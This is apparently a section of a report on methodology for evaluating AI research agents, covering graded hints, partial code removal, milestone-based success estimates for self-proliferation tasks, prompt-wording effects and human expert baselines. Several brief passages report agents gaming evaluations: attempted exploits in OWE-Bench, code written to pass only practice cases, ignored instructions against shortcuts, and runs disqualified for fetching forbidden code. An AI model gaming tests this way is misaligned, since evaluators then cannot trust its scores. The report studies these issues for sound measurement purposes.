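*RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to extend 12 published AI papers. The agent receives the paper, its code and an expert's description of a new experiment. One task is to test whether a new meaning for an existing word is harder for language models to learn than an invented word. A run succeeds if its results match those of the expert's implementation, which is not available online.

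The researchers wrote two levels of hints. Location hints name the file or function to edit, or say where to find a piece of information. Step-by-step hints add a breakdown of the expert's solution, and the agent keeps the location hints as well. Each agent attempted each task five times per level. These are the success rates in OpenHands, the better of the two scaffolds:

| Model | No hints | Location hints | Location and step-by-step hints |
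|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 42% | 62% | 50% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 33% | 43% | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | 40% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 37% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 8% | 22% | 13% |
| o1 | 0% | 8% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Edwards and colleagues expected the step-by-step hints to raise success rates substantially. Only GPT-5 and R1 did better with them than with location hints alone, and four models did worse.

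Claude 4.5 Opus gained 20 points from the location hints, then lost 12 when a second kind of help was added. Based on the spread of repeated runs on the same tasks, each change has a standard error of about 6 points, so the gain is well outside the noise and the loss is borderline. Most of the loss comes from one task, testing a model that handles images and text. Opus failed it five times without hints, solved it five times with location hints, and failed it five times with both kinds of help, although its code ran without errors each time.

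A similar reversal on a task about the board game Othello has a known cause. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the task in every run without the step-by-step hints and in none with them. The hints specified a helper function that the model couldn't use correctly, whereas without them it had written equivalent code itself. Claude 4 Sonnet solved the task every time with the same hints, so they weren't wrong. But they led the weaker model away from a solution it could implement, much as the reference solutions in *InnovatorBench* did on data tasks.

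These reversals make "the least help at which the agent succeeds" an incomplete summary. Opus needs location hints for the image-model task, but more help makes it fail again, so the evaluator should report results at every level of help.

Hints can also reveal only a limited amount about agents that score zero, because they tended to help these agents less. Edwards and colleagues suggest that an agent needs some basic competence to use hints. The hints did separate o1 from R1 slightly, but o1's 8% came entirely from one task. On two of the 12 tasks, all 14 combinations of model and scaffold scored zero at every level, across 210 runs per task.

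Hints can also save effort without raising the score. With both kinds, Opus processed 31% fewer prompt tokens than with none.

All these scores are probably lower than the models could reach, because the agents weren't allowed to run Python and so couldn't test their work. Claude 4.5 Opus is also well behind current models.

### The same unaided score, different curves

GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet look equally good without hints:

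| | No hints | Location hints | Both kinds | Gain from no hints to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 37% | 43% | +17 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | 40% | 35% | +8 points |

The models look equal in the first column alone, but GPT-5 leads by 8 points when given both kinds of hint. This might suggest that GPT-5 is better at following a detailed plan, which would matter to a laboratory that intends to write such plans.

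However, the whole difference comes from the Othello task. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had kept solving it, both models would have scored 43%. Curves can distinguish models with equal unaided scores, but with 12 tasks the evaluator has to check which tasks cause the difference.

### Withholding code instead of adding hints

An evaluation can also vary assistance by deleting parts of a working solution. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf et al., 2025) starts with the complete code of four published papers and deletes between one and five important functions. The agent has to rewrite the missing functions from the paper's description, run the experiments and report results within 5% of the correct ones. The task would range from only running the code, if nothing were deleted, to replicating the paper from scratch, as in PaperBench, if everything were.

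Success fell steeply between one missing function and two. The last column is a calculation from the first, explained below:

| Model | One function missing | Two missing | Expected for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

With five functions missing, most models' scores fell close to zero. Kim and colleagues treat the drop as evidence that agents struggle as they approach full replication. But an agent that must get two functions right instead of one will fail more often even if each function is no harder. If it has a 36.5% chance of getting each one right, and the two are independent, its chance of getting both right is 0.365², or 13.3%.

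The actual scores are not far below these expected ones, except for GPT-4o mini's. With 94 samples at this level, 9.6% is nine successes and 13.3% would be twelve or thirteen. So most of the drop probably comes from having more code to write, and only a little from having less surrounding code to learn from. Scoring each function separately would show how much the surrounding code helps.

The mix of papers also changes as more functions are removed. One of the four papers supplies 33 of the 85 functions, or 39%. Because a longer list allows many more combinations, the same paper supplies 54% of all possible pairs and 86% of all possible sets of five. If Kim and colleagues drew evenly from all combinations, the results for five missing functions mostly concern that paper. An evaluator could avoid this by deleting each paper's functions in a fixed order, so that each level removes one more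 function from the same code.

The researchers also varied a second kind of help, the text of the paper. With one function missing from the code, GPT-4o scored 35.3% with the paper and 34.1% without it, because it could often work out the missing function from the rest. With four missing, it failed completely without the paper. The value of help therefore depends on what else the agent has. An evaluator who tested only with nearly complete code would have wrongly concluded that the paper was of little use.

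CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of published papers, withholds instructions and finished work instead of functions. At the easy level, the agent gets the output of the paper's code and must find the answers in it. At the medium level, it gets a ready-made software environment and instructions for running the code. At the hard level, it gets only the code and its general documentation, and must install everything itself.

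The three levels test different skills, so their scores don't measure one ability at three difficulties. The easy level mostly tests reading, while the hard level adds installing old software. A drop from medium to hard therefore shows where the agent has trouble.

### Background knowledge and subtasks

Some benchmarks offer agents knowledge that a human specialist would already have. SciCode, which *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes as research-level coding in mathematics, physics and chemistry, can be run with or without background notes written by scientists. ScienceAgentBench, which has agents write programs for data-driven research, can also be run with or without expert knowledge.

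Comparing the two versions helps show whether an agent fails because it doesn't know the science or because it can't program it. This works only if the notes explain the science and leave the programming to the agent. Naming the right equation for the problem may already settle the main decision, which turns the note into an approach suggestion.

Cybench is a set of tasks from hacking contests, divided into subtasks. An evaluator can give the agent the whole problem or guide it through a series of smaller questions. Subtasks let evaluators score partial progress, but they also reveal the order of the steps and which facts matter. Evaluators should therefore report guided and unguided scores separately.

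### Starting an agent partway through

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used subtasks to estimate very small chances of success. Their tasks concerned self-proliferation, an agent's ability to acquire resources and spread by itself, and included installing a model and implementing a research paper. They divided each task into milestones and helped the agent by starting some runs with the earlier milestones already complete.

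If an agent must pass n milestones in order, then

chance of the whole task = chance of passing milestone 1 × chance of passing 2 after 1 × … × chance of passing n after n − 1

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each 5% of the time. It completes the whole task once in 400 attempts on average. In 100 ordinary runs, it would probably never succeed, and about 95 of them would fail at the first milestone and provide no data on the second. Running each milestone 100 times instead gives an estimate of the whole-task success rate with roughly a tenth of the variance.

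The task "Implement paper" had four milestones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) recounts that Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues calculated an upper limit of below one in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task.

That seems a very strong conclusion from 40 failures. If a model had failed 40 attempts at the whole task, the same statistical method would have given an upper limit of about one in 12. Nearly all the added confidence comes from multiplying four small probabilities. This is reasonable only if the agent must pass each milestone in order and its chances from a prepared starting point match its chances after doing the earlier work itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* also questions the second assumption.

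In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the method on ten short tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could sometimes complete. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish, then ran each milestone 100 times. When a run counted as a success only if it passed every milestone, the estimate agreed with the true success rate on nine of the ten tasks.

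Evaluators usually care only whether the agent's final answer is right. By that standard, the true success rate was above the estimate's 97.5% interval on seven tasks, because agents reached correct answers by routes that skipped or rearranged the milestones. The researchers chose highly sequential tasks, which should have favored the method, so the error would probably be larger in open-ended research.

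### Counting an expert's help in bits

When an agent failed all ten runs at a milestone, Phuong and colleagues switched to expert best-of-N. UK Government BEIS's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, an open version of the tasks, describes the procedure. At each step, the model proposes 16 actions, and the program sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert picks the first one that would make progress, and the agent carries it out.

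The agent couldn't have done this alone, so the method counts the expert's information against it, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Picking one of five equally likely options takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits.

The options in this method are not equally likely, because the model has ranked them. If the expert picks option i, the charge is

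bits = log₂(i × (i + 1))

which comes from assuming that option i is the right one with probability 1 / (i(i + 1)). These probabilities add up to 1 over an endless list. Options further down are less probable, so picking them costs more:

| Option picked | Assumed probability | Bits charged |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| 2nd | 1/6 | 2.6 |
| 3rd | 1/12 | 3.6 |
| 5th | 1/30 | 4.9 |
| 16th | 1/272 | 8.1 |

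The method estimates the agent's chance of succeeding alone by multiplying the probabilities over all the steps. If the expert picks the first option twice, then the fifth, then the second, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/30 × 1/6, or one in 720, and the agent receives about 9.5 bits of help.

Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were far too low on all ten tasks and had little relation to the true rates. Here are five of the tasks:

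| Task | True success rate | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |
| Calculating quantities of freon | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Following clues through folders | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Programs based on the Collatz sequence | 76% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
| Modifying a simple program twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The doubling task shows how the estimate can be far too low. The agent nearly always gets the task's eight easy milestones right. But even the first option counts as one bit, so the method gives each step at most a 50% chance of success. Eight correct steps add up to at least eight bits, and the estimate cannot exceed 1/256, or 0.4%.

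A different conversion from bits to probabilities wouldn't solve this. As Højmark and colleagues point out, someone could add trivial steps to an easy task until it required as many bits as a hard one. The two tasks would still have very different success rates, so no formula could convert that number of bits into the right probability for both.

Their test used only three guided runs per task, so the individual estimates are rough. The researchers also left failed guided runs out of the averages. That should have raised the estimates, but they were still too low.

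The expert could instead count how many of the 16 options would make progress, which might give a better estimate. If 12 would, the step's success rate would be 12/16, or 75%, and easy steps would carry almost no penalty. However, the expert would have to judge all 16 options at every step, and some that seem useless might still lead to success later.

Bits may still be useful for comparing two agents on the same milestone, which is closer to the method's original purpose of distinguishing agents that nearly have an ability from those that are far from it. But an agent that works in many small commands needs more bits than one that writes a single long script. Sorting by probability also tends to favor short actions, since each extra token lowers the probability of the whole action. An evaluator should therefore report the number of steps alongside the bits.

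Information also helps explain why the same written hint affects agents differently. In the earlier worked example, agent A was equally likely to choose any of five approaches, and agent B chose the best one 80% of the time. Naming the best approach gives A 2.3 bits of information but gives B only log₂(1/0.8), or 0.3 bits, because B was already likely to choose it.

### Conditions for a usable scale

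The levels of assistance should be nested, with each adding something to everything in the level below. Otherwise, a higher score at one level may only mean that the agent makes better use of that kind of help. Edwards and colleagues' hints are nested, but Zhao and colleagues' single hints in the speedrun are not.

Each level also has to add information that brings the agent closer to the solution. *Sanzaru* (2026), in which three agents must work out how to communicate, has three levels of hints that state the same general principles in increasing detail. The most detailed level names roles and prescribes a procedure, but no level includes information about the particular puzzle. In a test with GPT-5.6-Luna, none of the levels raised the success rate. In this report's terms, these hints are closer to general advice than to task hints.

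*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) contains a more finely divided scale. It was designed for tutoring programming students and has eight levels, from encouragement to the complete solution. Five of them could be adapted to the speedrun, with these invented examples:

| Level of help in tutoring | Possible hint in the speedrun |
|---|---|
| Point to the relevant concept | "Look at the optimizer." |
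| Ask a leading question about the next step | "Could the optimizer treat matrices differently from other weights?" |
| Describe the approach in words | "Use Muon for the matrices and keep the old optimizer for the rest." |
| Give pseudocode with key lines missing | An outline of Muon without its central calculation |
| Show the full solution | The script of the next record |

To nest these levels, the evaluator would include the earlier hints at each level. The tutoring scale also has a worked example from a different problem, which fits less well because it doesn't contain the previous level's description of the approach.

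Evaluators should write the hints before they see the results. If they write a hint about a mistake they saw one model make, it will probably help that model more than a model that fails in some other way. *Memphis* partly avoids this by basing its hint on what an earlier system had to find out, but agents that share that system's weaknesses may still benefit most.

Longer hints can change the score just by making the prompt longer, as Zhao and colleagues suspected with o3-mini. The evaluator can add neutral text to the shorter versions, but Nabi and colleagues found that even an irrelevant sentence can affect results, so it's worth testing the neutral text without any hint. Length probably matters less in long agent runs. In Edwards and colleagues' simpler scaffold, their two kinds of hint together added fewer than 500 tokens to Claude 4 Sonnet's prompts, so length is unlikely to explain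 the scores that fell.

Someone also has to check that the hints are correct. *Scaf-GRPO* (2025), which uses hints to train models in mathematics, has a language model rate the hints for accuracy, clarity, how little they give away and how distinct the levels are. A model trained with the better-rated hints scored 50.9%, against 49.0% for one trained with the others. The paper presents this as validation of the ratings, but a single comparison with a gap of about two points is weak support.

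A more direct check is to give a person or a strong agent the most detailed hint and see whether they can then solve the task. Edwards and colleagues used their hints partly for this purpose. This test leaves the two tasks that no agent solved in doubt, even though the experts' own solutions worked. On one of them, code from several agents ran without errors in every hinted run but gave the wrong numbers. The success rate alone doesn't show whether the hint left out something important or the agents all made mistakes.

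Finally, an evaluator needs nearly 100 independent runs at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 60%, and nearly 400 for a rise from 45% to 55%. Running the same tasks at every level reduces the number somewhat, because differences between tasks cancel out. But repeating a few tasks many times can't show whether the curve would look the same on other tasks, so new tasks are usually more useful than extra repeats.

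## Instructions on how to work, and the wording of the task

An evaluator can tell an agent how to work without naming a method or saying how much time remains. Instructions such as "Read the prior work first" and "test each change before you keep it" would suit almost any research task, so they are general advice rather than task hints. Evaluators add them because good researchers work this way. Evaluators also have to choose how to word the task, and two prompts with the same meaning may produce different scores.

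### Researching first

Agents in OWE-Bench can search a stored copy of the web, but under the default prompt they did so in only 13% of runs. Cole and colleagues therefore instructed two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to look into earlier work on the problem before coding and to reuse whatever suited the task. With this instruction, the agents searched in 79 of 80 runs across five tasks.

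The control runs had the same instruction but no web access, so those agents had to research from memory and the files on the machine. The difference in score between the two groups was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% CI −0.035 to 0.035).

This comparison measures what web access adds once an agent has been told to do research, not the effect of the instruction, which both groups received. If thinking about prior work raised scores by five points, it would do so in both groups, and the difference between them would still be zero. Measuring the instruction's effect would require running the same tasks with web access and the default prompt. The controls also ran two days after the search runs, which is a minor weakness.

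Searching seems to have added so little because the models could usually come up with the same ideas without it. In the logs, 132 of the 180 retrieved ideas that reached an agent's final work also appeared in the same model's runs without the web. Search mostly supplied details, such as the exact syntax of a hardware instruction. One Opus run had a faster working program nine minutes after looking that up. Searching might help more on a research question newer than the model's training data.

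### Validating each change

Cole and colleagues tested another instruction more directly. They gave each of the 192 finished submissions on the building and function-ordering tasks to two new runs, with a different prompt for each run. Both prompts explained that the earlier work was in place and that the agent had an hour to improve it. One also told the agent to compare each change with the current submission on the practice cases, and to resubmit the original if nothing did better.

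Agents with this instruction resubmitted the work unchanged in 18% of runs, against 3% with the neutral prompt. They also ran the practice scorer more often, 6.6 times against 5.4. But their scores were no better (−0.1 points, 95% CI −1.8 to 1.7). The average combines four rather different results:

| Model and task | Before the extra hour | After, neutral prompt | After, told to validate | Effect of the instruction |
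|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, concrete buildings | 33.6 | 35.4 | 34.2 | −1.2 |
| Opus, rearranging functions | 47.0 | 41.9 | 46.6 | +4.7 |
| Sol, concrete buildings | 54.0 | 56.5 | 55.3 | −1.2 |
| Sol, rearranging functions | 81.9 | 84.8 | 82.2 | −2.6 |

The instruction seems to have made agents more cautious. This caution raised scores where another hour of work did harm and lowered them where more work helped. The 95% intervals for all four effects include zero, so this pattern may be partly due to chance.

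Caution also prevented more improvements than mistakes. The share of runs that improved the submission fell from 54% to 35%, while the share that made it worse fell only from 25% to 23%. An instruction to validate can't do much if the agent has nothing reliable to validate against, and the practice cases were a poor guide to the hidden ones. In 39 of the 44 validated runs that ended worse than they started, the practice score had stayed the same or risen.

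Cole and colleagues conclude that, except for the stated time limit, instructions change what agents do more than how well they score. The validation test supports this for two tasks, where it rules out an average gain of more than about two points. The research test supports only the claim that instructions change behavior. This is little evidence for a general rule, particularly since the workflow Wen and colleagues prescribed appeared to slow their agents' progress.

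### Planning, checking and keeping to the intended method

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) reports thousands of runs, done in preparation for a Google competition, in which coding agents tried to fix reported bugs in public Python projects. In one comparison, an agent running the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, Google's open model, solved the task in 13 of 32 runs when it was told to check its work before submitting, and in 11 of 32 when it was not. It worked 6% longer with the instruction.

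Another agent's total rose from 41 to 44 of 70 tasks when an analysis step was added to its prompt. Neither gain can be distinguished from chance. The version with the analysis step also ran in a separate session, and Nguyen had developed it while looking at results on the same tasks.

Prescribing a procedure can also lower performance. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), language models had to judge whether a piece of code met its description. Asking them to also explain their judgment and propose a fix lowered their accuracy by about 20 to 40 percentage points compared with simpler prompts. Perhaps a model that has to fix a fault is more likely to report one. The study tested single answers from older models such as GPT-4o, so it is weak evidence about agents that can run and test the code.

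An instruction to follow the intended method is different, because it can be worthwhile even when it lowers the score. It tells the agent not to take shortcuts, such as writing code that works only on the practice cases, and so removes points the agent hasn't earned. It would have removed few points in OWE-Bench, where Cole and colleagues found attempted exploits in 38 of 2,912 runs, and setting the resulting scores to zero lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points. The instruction matters more where shortcuts raise scores further, provided the agent follows it. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study didn't always follow it.

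### The same task in other words

Concern about wording comes from tests in which a model gives a single short answer. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that formatting alone moved scores by up to 76 points in a 2024 study by Melanie Sclar and colleagues. Its own experiments changed only the character that separates the examples in a prompt, and accuracy shifted by as much as 30 points. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) cites earlier findings that paraphrasing the instructions can reverse the ranking of two models.

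Some of this variation came from the grading. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. Rigid answer matching counts a correct answer as wrong if the model phrases it unexpectedly, and a new template can change the phrasing. When another language model judged the answers instead, scores varied much less between templates and the ranking of the models was steadier. Many research benchmarks grade by running the submitted code or measuring a trained model's error, so answer phrasing should affect their scores less.

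More recent models also seem steadier across prompts. The technical report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) averaged eight runs for each of several prompts, then calculated the standard deviation of those averages. On three benchmarks of science, general knowledge and mathematics, it was between 0.4 and 0.8 points for Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA's small open model, between 0.3 and 0.6 for a Qwen3 model, and between 1.1 and 1.9 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The prompts differed in level of detail and answer format as well as wording, so scores would probably have varied less than these figures if only the wording had changed.

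There is less evidence on longer work:

- *PentestEval* (2025) paraphrased the prompts for the separate stages of a security test. Results changed by at most 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 1 for GPT-4o and Qwen-Max, and by up to 0.16 for the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. It tried one paraphrase per prompt and didn't reword a complete agent run.
- *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) has models play the participants in studies of people. Three wordings of the same instructions moved the score by up to 8.8 points, while changing the design of the agent moved it by more than 32.

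*HumanStudy-Bench* calls the effect of paraphrasing negligible. That is fair relative to 32 points, but a difference of 8.8 points would be enough to change which research agent scores higher in many comparisons.

A rewrite can also change the information in a prompt without the evaluator noticing. *RealSWE* (2026) varies information and style separately in requests to coding agents, and finds that statements of the desired behavior and the reason for the request are particularly valuable. An evaluator who shortens a prompt by cutting the reason for the request therefore removes valuable information.

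None of these experiments reworded the instructions for an agent doing machine learning research. Wording may matter less for such an agent than in an exam, because an agent that misreads an ambiguous sentence may discover its mistake when it runs the code. But the misreading could also lead it to choose a different first experiment, which would affect everything that follows.

### Four accidental changes to a prompt

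Nguyen's November 2026 case study is the largest test on complete agent runs. Before a conversation reaches a model, software adds labels and markers that show who wrote each part. Setups can do this differently, so the model receives different text even when the evaluator wrote the same instructions. The case study compared four such variations, all from real setups, with the competition's official version.

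The agent used Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, on 231 coding tasks from 15 projects. It attempted every task four times in each of the five versions, for 4,620 runs. Runs of each task alternated between the versions, so changes in machine load affected them all about equally. Nguyen decided how to analyze the results before seeing any, and a program confirmed that each run's prompts contained the intended change and no other.

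| Change from the official version | Requests changed | Change in success rate, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Different label on the output of tools | 89% | −0.3 (−2.8 to 2.2) |
| Different template, which opens a reasoning passage after each tool result | 85% | +0.8 (−1.4 to 2.9) |
| No summaries when the history grows long | 21% | +0.2 (−2.0 to 2.5) |
| Earlier reasoning removed from the history | 90% | −2.1 (−4.4 to 0.4) |

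The agent solved the task in 23.8% of runs with the official version, and none of the four changes had a detectable effect. After correcting for testing four changes, the intervals still include effects from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 3.5 points. The new label and the new template are closest to pure changes of form. The other two changes also alter what the agent can look back on, which makes the null result more surprising.

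Removing the earlier reasoning did change how the agent worked, though the success rate alone would not have shown it. The average run time rose from 78 to 137 seconds, and the share of runs that reached the five-minute limit unsolved rose from 1.8% to 11.5%.

Differences between versions could also show up on only 83 of the small model's 231 tasks, because it never solved 135 of them under any version and solved another 13 in every run. A loss of 2.1 points over all the tasks is a loss of about 5.7 points on those 83. The same changes might be easier to detect on a research task with a continuous score, where almost every run could show a small effect.

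### Telling a wording effect from chance

Nguyen's attempts to improve the same agent show that a prompt's apparent gain can be noise. Five variants, four with changed prompts and one with a changed reasoning limit, each made 96 attempts at a set of 48 tasks. All five beat the original, the best by 6.2 points. On 72 new tasks with four attempts each, the agent succeeded in 62 of 288 attempts with the best prompt and 63 with the original.

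The original's total in that first comparison was the lowest of its three sessions, which made all five variants look better relative to it. Nguyen also calculates that even if the five variants had been no better than the original, the best of them would have led by 2.4 points on average. An evaluator who tries several wordings and reports the highest score will overstate the gain in the same way.

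A smaller, invented case shows how quickly a difference can disappear. An evaluator runs a research agent once with each of two wordings, gets 40 and 45, and concludes that the second is better. Two more runs of each give:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 40 | 46 | 37 | 41 |
| Wording 2 | 45 | 38 | 43 | 42 |

The 5-point lead has shrunk to 1. The standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points, and with so few runs the 95% interval is about −8 to +10. Even a 5-point lead would have left zero inside the interval. The three runs don't show that the wordings are equivalent either. With this much scatter, the evaluator would need about a dozen runs of each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point effect.

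When there are several models as well as several wordings, the evaluator can split each score into parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + wording effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

The model effect is how far a model's average lies from the overall mean, and the wording effect is the same difference for a wording. The interaction is how much a particular model gains or loses with a given wording beyond those two effects. Run-to-run variation is the scatter that remains when the model and wording stay the same. An analysis of variance separates these four parts, and the variance of each shows how much it contributes.

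The evaluator needs at least two runs of each combination to tell the interaction from run-to-run variation. With only one run of each, chance differences look like sensitivity to wording. For this reason, *Brittlebench* (2026), which divides the variance among question difficulty, wording and repeated runs, treats its reported figure for wording as an upper bound.

The name of a variance component can mislead, too. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes about 1% of the variance in its reasoning tests to repeated runs and leaves about a quarter unexplained. The 1% covers shifts that affect a whole run. If a model gets one question right in the first run and a different one right in the second, its total stays the same and the change falls into the unexplained quarter. Individual answers are therefore probably much less repeatable than the 1% suggests.

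Scores also vary because some tasks are harder than others. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that stable differences between problems account for 59% to 95% of the variance on a code benchmark, depending on the model. Unlimited repeats could therefore remove at most 41% of the variance when predicting scores on new problems, and only 5% for some models.

Comparing two wordings on the same tasks avoids much of this. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same idea to pairs of models, subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question.

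### How an interaction can reorder models

A wording that helps every model equally can't change their order. An interaction can, as in this invented example:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 41 | 45 | 43 |
| Model B | 45 | 37 | 41 |
| Average | 43 | 41 | 42 |

Model B's score of 45 with the first wording is the overall mean of 42, minus 1 for the model, plus 1 for the wording, plus 3 for the interaction. Model B leads by 4 points with the first wording but trails by 8 with the second, so on average it trails by 2. An evaluator who tried only the first wording would have ranked the models in the wrong order, and repeating the test with that wording would have made the evaluator more confident in that ranking.

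Cole and colleagues' validation test may contain a real case of an instruction affecting models differently. On the function-ordering task, the instruction raised Opus's score by 4.7 points and lowered Sol's by 2.6. These effects differ by 7.3 points, with a standard error of roughly 3.4, though this contrast is singled out partly because it is the largest in the table. Sol was about 40 points ahead, so the order of the models didn't change, but a 7-point shift would be enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models.

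Averaging over several wordings reduces the interaction's influence. Let I be the standard deviation of the interaction and R that of repeated runs. If each of two models runs n times with each of k wordings, then

variance of the gap between the models = 2 × (I²/k + R²/(kn))

More runs of the same wording shrink only the second term, while more wordings shrink both. Suppose I is 3 points, R is 5, and the evaluator can afford 12 runs per model:

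| Design | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|
| One wording, 12 runs | 4.7 points |
| Four wordings, three runs each | 2.9 points |
| 12 wordings, one run each | 2.4 points |

Even unlimited runs of one wording would leave a standard error of 4.2. Using 12 wordings gives the most precise average, but using four wordings with three runs each also shows how large the interaction is, which is probably worth losing half a point of precision.

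This average is meaningful only if all the wordings describe the same task. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires them to have the same task content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring. A version that adds "plan before you code" or omits the time limit does not meet this requirement, so the evaluator should report each such version as a separate condition. Averaging over wordings also does not remove any bias from the scoring method, because every run shares it.

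## What human experts and agents are each told

Evaluators can compare two models fairly by giving both the same prompt. Comparing an agent with a human expert this way is less fair, because a person and a language model know different things before they read the prompt. The aim is information parity, meaning that human experts and agents receive equivalent information about a task, which sometimes requires giving them different text.

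### Why identical text is not enough

PaperBench reminds its agents that the file reader shows files one page at a time and that they should do the work themselves. A person who can scroll through a PDF would have little use for these reminders, but without them an agent might miss much of the paper.

People also have information that is not in the prompt. They remember similar projects, can tell roughly how much time has passed, and may be able to ask the organizers what an ambiguous sentence means. An agent in an unattended run cannot ask anyone and has no built-in way to track time.

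An agent may remember a published solution from training. PaperBench forbids agents from using the original authors' code. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses and disqualified 10 of 646 runs. This search detects agents that open the code online, but not agents that remember it. They thought the models of early 2025 were probably unaffected because the papers were so recent, but expected memorized solutions to be a problem with later models. Claude Opus 4.7's recall of speedrun records suggests they were right about later models.

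Let A(i) and H(i) be the mean scores of agents and humans with information i. If the agents have information a and the humans have information h, the published gap is

A(a) − H(h) = [A(a) − H(a)] + [H(a) − H(h)]

Here A(a) − H(a) is the agents' lead when people have the same information as the agents, and H(a) − H(h) is how much that information would raise people's scores. In a hypothetical evaluation, agents score 60 and people score 40, but people would score 55 with the agents' information. Information then accounts for 15 of the 20 points between them. An evaluator who measures only A(a) and H(h) cannot tell how much of the gap comes from information.

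### RE-Bench at two, eight and 32 hours

In *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2025) made one of the first direct comparisons of human experts and AI agents on machine learning research. They collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts at the benchmark's seven tasks, which METR first released in 2024. The experts worked in the same environments as the agents. Of their attempts, 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the team's own strong solutions.

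With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Wijk and colleagues conclude that people made better use of additional time.

Human experts and agents work in the same environment, with the same machine and materials. On most of the tasks, the environment also includes a scoring function that measures the current solution exactly, so both could check whether a change helped.

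The humans and agents may still have had different information about time. All the human attempts lasted eight hours, so the two-hour human score presumably comes from partway through them. Someone who expects to work all day may spend the first two hours reading, while someone with a two-hour deadline would try to get something working. If the agents were told about their shorter budget, the comparison at two hours favored them, and their fourfold lead probably overstates their advantage.

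The 32-hour result has a different complication, because the hours are a total over separate attempts. The human result is the best of four eight-hour attempts, mostly by different experts. Some of the humans' lead may come from the experts' varied backgrounds, since repeated attempts by one model all start from the same knowledge. The result is also weak evidence of what one expert could do in 32 hours.

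The crossover is also out of date. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview with one of the benchmark's creators, puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 between the 10th and 40th percentile of human experts over eight hours. METR has since converted the scores to pass or fail. As Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, an agent passes if it reaches the average score of human runs that lasted seven to nine hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a table of results from METR's run logs, gives these pass rates:

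| Model | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% |
| Grok 4 | 44% |

If METR kept the same pass mark, Opus 4.6 almost always did at least as well as the average expert in a working day. That is a lower standard than beating the best experts, since the average probably includes attempts that scored zero. Newer models' training data may also have included information about the tasks. Even so, the 2024 crossover is out of date as a description of current agents, particularly as models stronger than Opus 4.6 have since appeared.

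### PaperBench's human baseline

For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, a doctorate in machine learning. All had passed a CV check and a technical test. The researchers collected three attempts at each of four papers and assigned people to the papers they felt most confident about replicating.

The human experts received the same paper and clarifications as the agents, and their instructions were as close as possible to the agents' instructions. The human version also explained what the researchers expected of the work and how to set up the computer. Participants could use any tools, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, but not the forbidden websites. The human score therefore measures the performance of experts with access to AI tools. It is a sensible baseline for judging whether an agent can do what researchers now do, but it does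 not measure unaided human skill.

People worked part-time over as much as four weeks and recorded their hours, including time when experiments ran unattended. They could presumably think about the paper between sessions without recording that time. o1 worked continuously for up to 36 hours in the scaffold that does not let it end a run early.

On three of the papers, the humans scored 41.4% after 48 hours and o1 scored 26.6%. The human attempt at the fourth paper ended after 24 hours, so the researchers left it out of this comparison. o1 led in the early hours, and the humans overtook it after about 24 hours.

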